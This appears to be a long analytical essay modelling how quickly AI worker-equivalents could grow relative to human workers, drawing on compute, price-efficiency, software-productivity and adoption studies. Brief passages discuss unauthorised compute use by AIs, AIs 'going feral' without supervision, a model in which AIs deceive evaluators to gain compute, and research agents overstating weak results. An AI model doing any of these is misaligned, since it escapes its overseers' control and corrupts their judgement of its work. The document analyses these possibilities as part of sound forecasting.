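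These disagreements affect only the starting gap. The parity time depends more on how fast OpenAI and its competitors can increase the number of tokens or reduce the number a task requires.

### How much hardware there is, and who uses it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since provided better estimates of the hardware, covering five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last column below converts its medians into worker-equivalents at the 2025 ratio of about 15 per H100-equivalent, assuming each developer uses half its compute to run models. That was roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, but it is a guess for the others.

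| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

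Together these developers could run about 45 million worker-equivalents, but they used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the time, allowing three months for customers to install the chips they had bought. If all of this compute ran models like GPT-5, it would support about 230 million worker-equivalents, and the gap would be 15-fold instead of 500-fold. The 500-fold case compares one company's AI workers with all the world's human workers, so a modeller interested in all AI should start from a smaller gap.

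The 230 million estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is lower, at 33 to 171 million frontier agents, even though it covers chips shipped through 2027, because it is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory instead of arithmetic operations. A running model needs both memory and processing time, and whichever runs out first limits the number of instances.

The growth rates are clearer. OpenAI says its data centres had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of those two years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

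One company can grow faster than the world's hardware by taking a larger share of it. When OpenAI rents chips that another firm was using to run a model, OpenAI's AI population grows and the other firm's shrinks. This can't continue for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the world's compute. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

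The chip supply depends on spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI thinks that together these trends would increase the world's computing capacity two- to threefold a year. Total capital spending on AI is approaching \$1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, so it can't keep growing by 70% a year for many more years unless economic growth speeds up dramatically.

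### Twenty-five times as many AIs each year

The best-known estimate of how fast the number of AIs could grow comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that existing trends could support an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year. The estimate takes compute into account. Each year, inference hardware (the chips used to run models) grows very roughly 2.5-fold and running efficiency improves about tenfold, which multiply to give 25.

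In the 500-fold case, and leaving out human growth, the parity time is

$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(500)}{\ln(25)} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

With hardware growth alone, the denominator is $\ln(2.5)$ and parity takes 6.8 years. (Human population growth would add about a month to that.) The time to parity is about 11,000 times the original 90 minutes in the first calculation and 40,000 times in the second.

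In the slower case, efficiency doesn't improve and the AI companies need 500 times as much hardware, or about 240 million H100-equivalents. At \$40,000 each, these would cost \$9.6 trillion. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, they would draw around 260 gigawatts, about as much as 200 million average American homes. A model that treats compute as free leaves out both the spending and the power demand, though cheaper and more efficient chips would reduce these figures.

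MacAskill and Moorhouse use the 25-fold figure to estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it matched human research effort. They think 25 may be too low, because developers could use some of the gains to make AIs smarter instead of more numerous, and because improvements after initial training might add another factor of 3. At 75-fold growth, parity would take 1.4 years. They also consider a conservative scenario in which training runs have stopped getting bigger, hardware doubles each year and algorithms improve by 2.5 times, so growth is fivefold and parity takes 3.9 years.

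On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold efficiency gain accounts for almost three-quarters of the 25-fold growth, so it deserves the closest look. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on prices. GPT-3.5 cost \$20 per million tokens at its release in late 2022. By early 2025, customers could buy a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, for about \$0.04. That is a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year.

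They also give a theoretical reason. Doubling the effective compute used in training very roughly halves the cost of running a model with a given level of ability. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has been growing more than tenfold a year. But part of that growth comes from larger training runs, so this route to cheaper AI workers also requires more hardware.

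### Price per token and price per task

An AI worker's output is the tasks it finishes, so the relevant price is the price per task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much. This distinction matters a great deal for newer models that reason at length before they answer, and hardly at all for a multiple-choice test that a model answers in a few words. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that harder tasks often require more steps.

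In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used to complete a test by the lowest price available at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then used a regression to estimate how fast the price fell for a constant score. Their main sample excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible customer wouldn't buy it.

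| Test | Yearly fall in price at a constant score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The first two results support a figure of around 5 to 10. The software data are so sparse that they are consistent with no fall. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance, so a single efficiency figure doesn't show the large differences between easy and difficult work. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

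However, a price can fall because chips become cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits, even if each chip runs no more instances than before. Cheaper chips help the population grow by letting companies buy more of them, but the 2.5-fold growth in hardware already includes those purchases. Counting the saving again as efficiency makes the modeled AI population grow too fast.

Gundlach and colleagues separated these effects by looking at open-weight models, which any cloud company can download and sell, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On AIME, the price of open-weight models fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for the full sample, which suggests that shrinking margins account for a factor of about 2.5. Chip costs for a given performance fell by 30% a year, which accounts for another factor of 1.4. That leaves a factor of 3.3 for better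 algorithms. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives 3.2.

Their estimate of about 3 is the closest available match for the efficiency term in the growth equation. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the AI population could grow 7.5-fold a year and would reach parity in 3.1 years. The 90% intervals for the two tests run from 1.4 to 7.9, which gives parity times of 5.1 to 2.1 years. Open-weight models may also improve at a different rate from the closed ones that most AI workers would run on.

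Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by between 3 and 18 times a year. New models do better partly because they use more compute. If the compute per task triples while the hardware grows 2.5-fold, the number of tasks it can handle falls by a sixth. The definition of a worker-equivalent avoids this problem by holding the tasks constant, but replacement in many jobs would require abilities that AIs don't have yet. A modeller can treat better algorithms as allowing more copies of an old model or a more capable model, but can't count the whole gain towards both.

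Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu built a hedonic price index, which accounts for product improvements by using regression to estimate what a given level of quality would cost each month. Zhu measured quality by combining scores from 64 benchmarks into one scale, and matched it with prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The natural logarithm of the price per token at constant quality fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). This means the price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold instead of tenfold. The index fell during 2025 but not between January and July 2026.

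Some of the difference comes from what the index measures. Zhu's headline figure covers the whole range of models on sale, giving no extra weight to popular ones. Gundlach and colleagues focus on the best-value models, which a company would choose if it wanted to run as many AI workers as possible. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest of the more capable models, its price fell by just 0.46 or 0.84 a year in logarithms, depending on the capability cut-off. In a small sample of 56 models with usage data, however, the weighted index fell by 3.07, which is more than twentyfold.

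The stall in 2026 might also have little to do with efficiency. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% that year because demand outstripped supply. Model prices could therefore have stayed level even if each chip was doing more work.

Benchmarks can also introduce error. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score rises without a matching rise in ability, and the price of ability appears to fall. Zhu found signs consistent with such leakage in six of the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 0.89 to 0.38 a year under one statistical treatment and from 0.51 to 0.34 under another. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, as well as on their ranking.

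Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen. The main estimate is that the log price fell by 0.48 a year, with an interval from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62. The token counts came from a single round of measurement in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks reported in an earlier version of the paper.

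Epoch AI reported a faster fall in September 2026. It found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level, including the choice of how long the model reasons. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on that cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure. The tenfold figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast prices have fallen at the cheap end of the market. It is probably too high for efficiency, because the fall in prices also reflects cheaper chips and thinner margins.

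The choice makes a difference of years, even with the same 2.5-fold growth in hardware:

| Source of the efficiency figure | Yearly gain | Population growth | Parity time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 1 | 2.5-fold | 6.8 years |
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7 | 4.2-fold | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms | 3 | 7.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, price per token | 10 | 25-fold | 1.9 years |
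| Epoch AI, cost of a given performance | 13 | 33-fold | 1.8 years |

### Growth from reinvested earnings

The growth equation leaves out the cost of the hardware that new instances need. If the AI population pays for its own expansion, its growth rate depends on how quickly an instance can earn enough to buy hardware for another.

Let $k$ be the cost of the hardware that one instance occupies, and let $\pi$ be its yearly net earnings, after electricity, upkeep and the cost of replacing worn-out chips. If the owners reinvest everything, the population $A$ earns $\pi A$ a year and each new instance costs $k$, so

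$$k\,\frac{dA}{dt} = \pi A \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad g = \frac{\pi}{k}$$

If each instance earns back the cost of its hardware in two years, the growth rate is 0.5 a year. If the owners take out half the profits, the rate falls to 0.25 a year.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of what an AI chip earns. Its revenue was running at \$30 billion a year by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI, and it had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents three months earlier. That is about \$25,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and a little less if one allows for the chips it added in between. Suppose an instance occupies one H100-equivalent, which costs \$40,000 and lasts five years. Replacing it costs \$8,000 a year. If electricity, upkeep and staff cost another \$5,000, the instance earns \$12,000 net, and

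$$g = \frac{12{,}000}{40{,}000} = 0.30 \text{ per year}$$

The population doubles every 2.3 years, so closing a 500-fold gap takes about 21 years. If efficiency also triples every year, closing the gap takes 4.4 years, provided the chip's earnings don't fall along with the price of each task.

The actual growth rate of AI hardware is much higher than 0.30. An instance would have to net \$37,000 a year to finance a 2.5-fold annual increase from its own earnings. Outside money makes up the difference, including large cloud companies' profits from other businesses. An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. A population model based only on reinvested earnings would therefore predict too late a date for replacement as long as investors keep paying.

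The formula can also give a very early date if the modeller assumes AIs earn human wages. One H100-equivalent supports about 15 worker-equivalents. If each worked 2,000 hours a year at \$50 an hour, the chip would bring in about \$1.5 million a year. It would earn back its cost in ten days, and the population would double every week and reach parity in two months.

In practice, AI work sells for much less than the human work it might replace. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task costs \$50 to \$100 when a software engineer does it and \$1 to \$10 with GPT-5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans on the longest tasks the models can complete with a 50% success rate. Three percent of \$1.5 million is about \$45,000, much closer to what Anthropic's chips bring in.

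Even if customers did pay human wages, chip factories could not double their output every week. Companies would bid against each other for existing chips, so $k$ would rise until $\pi/k$ fell to the rate at which manufacturers could expand supply.

### When compute is nearly free

An AI population can sometimes expand onto hardware that somebody has already paid for. The most common example is a training cluster. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects clusters of around 2027 to be able to run "millions of instances" of the model they trained. *Counting AGIs* also quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second each. By Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed,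 that equals the output of about 1.4 million people working eight-hour days.

Moving compute from research and training to running AI workers could add a large number of workers, but the proportional increase is small. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so if it stopped both and ran AI workers on all its compute, it would have twice as many. At 7.5-fold growth a year, a doubling brings parity forward by four months. To double the number again, OpenAI would have to build or rent another cluster, and $g_C$ already counts those chips.

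A lab that fills its training cluster with AI instances can't also use it to train its next model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds it odd to assume that a lab would run millions of instances on the cluster. If a lab alternated its chips between training and running instances, its AI population would rise and fall without growing over time. The AI 2027 scenario allots only 6% of the leading company's compute to its roughly one million fast-thinking AI researchers.

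Most of the AI chips operating in the world at the end of 2025 were already in use for other work, such as choosing what people see on social media or generating images. Anyone who wanted them for AI workers would have to outbid the present users. If all of them ran AI workers, there would be 33 times as many as OpenAI alone could run. That would reduce the 500-fold gap to 15-fold, and at 7.5-fold annual growth, parity would take 1.3 years instead of 3.1. Chips that stand idle at night are closer to free, but the extra copies have to stop when daytime customers return.

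Chips also have spare capacity while they are running, since they reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. Perfect use of the hardware would multiply the number of instances by 3 to 20. Engineers are unlikely to get near that, because processors often wait for data from memory. Any improvement they do make counts as an efficiency gain, and they can use up the slack only once.

Unauthorised use of compute would cost the AI population nothing, but it could add at most the same 33-fold increase. That increase could recur only as others bought more hardware, and the unauthorised use would end wherever owners noticed it and took their machines back.

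Hardware becomes free most reliably when a new model replaces an older one. The company can move its chips from the old model to the new one within hours, and the new model's population may grow from a few test copies to millions without any new chips. Treating compute as free is therefore a fair approximation in a forecast of how fast one model displaces another. The total number of AI workers changes only to the extent that the new model needs more or less compute for the same work.

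## Using benchmark scores as a growth advantage

A company that moves its chips to a new model usually expects the new model to do better work. Test scores are the most convenient evidence of that, so people may be tempted to use them to predict how fast AI will gain on human workers too. A *benchmark advantage* is a difference in scores or speed on a standard test. The 90-minute prediction uses one to justify its assumption that there will be demand for every new copy.

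### From a test score to a new instance

Suppose an AI model completes 80% of the tasks on a programming test, and human programmers given the same time complete 40%. Several things must happen before this result leads to more instances of the model. The model must also succeed at real programming, where tasks are longer and less clearly specified. Its code must end up in a finished product, and customers must pay for the product or a manager must approve it. The model's owner must then spend the money on compute for running more copies, rather than spend it on research or give the chips to another model. The model's advantage can shrink or grow at every step.

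A modeller who skips these steps might divide 80 by 40 and assume that AI worker-equivalents double relative to human workers in every half-year product cycle, which closes the 500-fold gap in 4.5 years. That figure looks sensible, but it depends on a half-year period that the modeller added. A demographic advantage is a rate per year, and the test result gives only a unitless ratio of scores, with no information about growth over time.

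It isn't clear which ratio to use. The AI succeeds twice as often as the programmers, fails a third as often (20% against 60%), and has six times their odds of success. With half-year cycles, these ratios give parity times of 4.5, 2.8 and 1.7 years respectively.

If each copy does twice as much work as a person, it counts as two worker-equivalents. That halves a gap of 500 to 250 and brings parity forward by one doubling, but it doesn't make the population grow faster. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million already accounts for the models' speed, because it is based on how many tokens they produce in a day. A modeller who adds speed again as a growth advantage counts it twice.

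Some test results do come with a rate. METR estimates a *time horizon* for each model, measuring task length by the time a skilled person would need. The 50% horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon, the length it completes 80% of the time, is several times shorter. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. That is a growth rate of about 2 a year, which the parity formula would convert to 3.1 years.

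The units are now right, but the horizon measures the length of a task, while the input to the formula is a number of workers. A company whose model progresses from one-hour to two-hour tasks has no reason to run exactly twice as many copies. Longer horizons mainly widen the range of work that AIs can do. Reliability matters too, because an employer who gives an AI tasks at its 50% horizon has to find and redo half of them.

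### How much of the advantage survives

*Pass-through* is the share of a measured advantage, in logarithms, that survives to a later stage. If AI multiplies output by $a_1$ at an early stage and by $a_2$ at a later one, the pass-through between them is

$$\phi = \frac{\ln(a_2)}{\ln(a_1)}$$

Logarithms suit this purpose because growth rates are also logarithmic and because the pass-throughs of successive steps multiply. If half the advantage remains after one step and half of that remains after the next, the combined pass-through is 0.25.

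The most detailed measurements come from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how each developer's output changed in the 30 weeks after adopting an AI tool with the change for a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They used developers from a year earlier because many who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

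The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the person, and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. Together, they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 180%, but the number of releases (published versions of a program) by only about 30%. The pass-through is

$$\phi = \frac{\ln(1.3)}{\ln(2.8)} \approx 0.25$$

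The comparison is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. But interactive agents alone raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, which also gives 0.25.

Now suppose that new models double AI's relative performance on a test every half year, and that a quarter of each improvement, in logarithms, reaches the growth of the AI population. The population then gains by a factor of $2^{0.25}$, or 1.19, in each half-year. With $\sigma$ now standing for the benchmark advantage added per cycle of length $T$, the parity time becomes

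$$t^{*} = \frac{T\,\ln(F)}{\phi\,\sigma}$$

which is about 18 years instead of 4.5. The inflation factor is $1/\phi$, or 4. This borrows a number from a different setting, as Demirer and colleagues measured people working with AI tools and did not measure AIs multiplying. It also leaves out the steps from a release to new compute, which have their own pass-through.

The figure depends on the starting stage as well:

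| Stage | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with interactive agents | Share of the agents' first-stage advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 0.50 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 0.35 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 0.24 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 0.09 |

The pass-through from lines of code to releases is 0.09. A modeller who measured AI's advantage by lines of code would therefore overstate its effect on finished products far more than one who counted commits.

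These estimates could be biased because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they started a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI, and found no long-run effect. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, they found a 23% increase in commits, which is well below 109% and may partly be a real effect. The estimates for releases cover fewer developers, because most had published nothing in the weeks before adoption.

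Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete data. Putting their fitted values into the standard formula for this kind of production, and holding human effort constant, an $x$-fold increase at one stage produces a $y$-fold increase at the next, where

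$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort. Its value is also 0.25, but it is a different quantity from pass-through. As $x$ grows without limit, $y$ approaches only 1.59. If the formula is applied at all five steps in the table, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%.

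Interactive agents have already exceeded that limit because they also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages. A pass-through of 0.25 therefore describes the tools and working habits of 2025, and a long-term forecast shouldn't treat it as fixed.

Software still has to attract users after its release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and use them. Either way, very little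 of the programming advantage led to more use.

### Passing a test and satisfying a person

Automated tests can accept work that a person would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

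The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR scaled the AI results to allow for this strictness, and estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated test. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. Unlike a human programmer, the AIs had one attempt and received no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that they are incapable of meeting the standard.

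Maintainers' rejecting half the work that passes the tests need not lower the pass-through. If an old model passes 30% of the tests and a new one 60%, and maintainers reject half of what each model gets through, the acceptance rates are 15% and 30%, so the new model's rate is still double the old one's. But the modeller has overestimated the number of worker-equivalents at the start. The initial gap is a factor of 1,000 instead of 500, which delays parity by one doubling.

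Growth would be slower only if acceptance by people improved more slowly than the test scores. METR found some evidence of this, with acceptance rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was smaller and statistically insignificant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that relies on AI for most of its code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use.

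Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Adoption itself added about 12%, and the rest came as developers used the tools more. Other statistical methods gave smaller increases. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for a typical company, because this one was unusually well placed to benefit.

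The developers' spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The logarithm of the second increase is 0.18 times that of the first. If a company buys 20 times as many tokens and gets 1.7 times as much finished work, a count of AI workers based on tokens, such as Epoch AI's, will grow far more than the amount of finished work.

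The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed roughly the same share of changes as before, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse, though this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. By automating review, the company removed part of the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe.

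Across the profession, the gains have been smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%. If people had kept writing as many functions as before and AI had added its own, output would have risen by 41%. Most of the AI's code must therefore have replaced code that people would have written, or gone into work that the output measure misses.

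### Paid projects and research papers

Freelance work provides a broader test, because clients pay for a whole project. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a benchmark of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent an average of 25 hours on each project. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

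When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. Eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, roughly double Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The first score therefore reflected the AIs of the time and was a poor guide to what AIs could do within a year.

The score is a share of tasks, so it belongs in the definition of the work that AIs can do, not in their growth rate. It rose more than sixfold in eight months, but another sixfold rise would take it to about 100%, after which it couldn't grow. The score might also overstate how close AIs are to doing whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect the index to rise along with AI's real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would not show that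 AI could do a digital job from end to end.

Research is less well defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days for each, \$3,000 of model use, extra credit for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

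The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats and continued. They spent less than half of their model budget, so a larger one would probably not have helped. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

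Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which AI agents beat human experts at improving a fixed, automatically scored target, and that kind of advantage did not help produce an acceptable paper.

If every paper is rejected, the pass-through is undefined because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A steady improvement in the agents' work could have no effect on acceptances for years, then a very large one once the papers met the standard. A single figure such as 0.25 would overstate the effect before that point and understate it just after.

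### Adoption as a growth rate

The straight-line rule for two growing populations also works for firms that use AI and firms that don't. If a share $p$ of firms use AI, the ratio of users to non-users is $p/(1-p)$, and its logarithm is the *log odds*. The slope of the log odds over time is already a rate per year, so the modeller doesn't have to invent a cycle length.

On one US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. The slope is

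$$\frac{\ln(0.22/0.78) - \ln(0.18/0.82)}{8/12} \approx 0.38 \text{ per year}$$

At that rate, half of US firms would use AI after another 3.4 years. If AI workers' demographic advantage equaled the slope, the 500-fold gap would take 16.5 years to close.

The adoption slope can be far lower than the growth rate of AI workers, because a firm counts as one user whether it runs one chatbot or a million agents. The 802 developers in He and colleagues' study worked for the same firm throughout, so their 20-fold increase in spending on Claude Code didn't change the number of firms using AI.

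Using the slope of AI adoption across firms as a growth advantage can make displacement look closer than it is. A firm that starts using AI may keep all its staff, or even hire more people if its sales grow. How many human jobs AI takes depends on the competition coefficient, which a count of firms using AI doesn't measure. The slope is most useful as a measure of how fast AI spreads from firm to firm.

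### Who decides which AIs multiply

A wolf would beat most dogs at hunting, yet there are far more dogs than wolves because people feed and breed dogs. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes a similar argument about AI. They accept Hendrycks's claim that AIs can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But domesticated animals also meet those conditions, and breeders choose which of their traits to pass on. AI developers and users can likewise select for obedience or a lack of aggression, and designers who understand a system can make large, deliberate changes to it. The more intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect AIs to be ruthless like the creatures that blind selection tends to produce.

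A high score is only one of the traits people might want in a model, along with others such as a low price. A company with a fixed budget can run ten times as many copies of a lower-scoring model if it costs a tenth as much, so the lower-scoring model can easily become the more numerous one.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for survival. Boudry returned to this in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which discusses a similar distinction by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry between breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises by itself in an open environment. A feral AI would need compute but nobody's approval, so a good test score would help it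 only if the score made it better at obtaining compute.

Even when people allot compute according to performance, today's best performer may not have the most successful descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. An AI's *fitness* is the amount of compute people give its successors. Since a successor can be very different from its parent, Harris represents the possible designs as a branching tree in which no design recurs.

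Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of an AI's descendants in each generation. Suppose two AIs each start with one unit of compute. The first AI's immediate successors receive three times as much compute as it had, but each later generation receives only 0.9 times as much as the one before. The second AI's line receives 1.2 times as much in every generation. The first AI would look much fitter in any test of immediate success, because its line has 3 units in the first generation and the second AI's has 1.2. By the fifth generation, however, the first line has 1.97 units and the second has 2.49.

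Average fitness doesn't have to rise over time in this model. Harris describes a line in which each AI produces one, less fit successor. To guarantee that fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach, he has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The model leaves out communication among AIs and doesn't let them change how they design successors in response to human behaviour, so it can't be used to predict when replacement would happen.

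Harris also considers what happens if AIs can deceive their human evaluators. If deception adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both. People would then give some AIs more compute for looking useful, and the growth of those AIs would overstate how much useful work they do. He suggests that basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement, might reduce this risk.

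If people used benchmark scores to decide which agents to keep or copy, a high score would be a growth advantage. Some research systems already work in roughly this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in Kirgis and colleagues' survey, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps a collection of the versions that do well on two programming tests. A modeller can reasonably use test scores to predict which agents will spread through that collection. But the collection consists of alternative designs, and adding more of them doesn't put any to work in a company.

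### The case for a larger advantage

Real-world success doesn't always lag behind test scores. Anthropic reports that its revenue was running at about \$9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and more than \$47 billion a year in May 2026. That is a fivefold increase in around five months, or a logarithmic growth rate of about 4 per year. If the number of AI workers grew at that rate, the 500-fold gap would close in 1.6 years, sooner than with the 25-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose.

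Customers pay for a model's work after judging it, so revenue is better evidence than a test score or a count of commits. Revenue also suggests that a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase demand. This may be because customers can switch. If two models cost the same, most customers might choose the slightly better one.

Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If an AI must get all ten steps of a task right, it completes the task 35% of the time with 90% success at each step, and 90% of the time with 99% success. A 10% improvement in the success rate at each step therefore produces a 2.6-fold improvement on the whole task, which is a pass-through of 10. A customer who had been checking everything might then decide that checking was no longer worthwhile and hand over much more work.

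Tests can also understate what AIs offer. Many record only whether an answer is right, not how long it took or what it cost. An AI that only equals a human's score may still be the better choice if it finishes in minutes and, as in Redwood Research's estimate, costs about 3% as much. Some skills that customers value have no standard test. And once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't show how much better the next one is.

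The studies of real work may also be too pessimistic, because firms take time to adapt. In He and colleagues' data, the effect of adopting AI reached twofold only after about nine months. They link the gain to accumulated use, though they can't separate it from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on its early adopters rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, became available, and they think better models are the main cause of such increases. Either way, a study that ended after a few weeks would have missed much of the gain.

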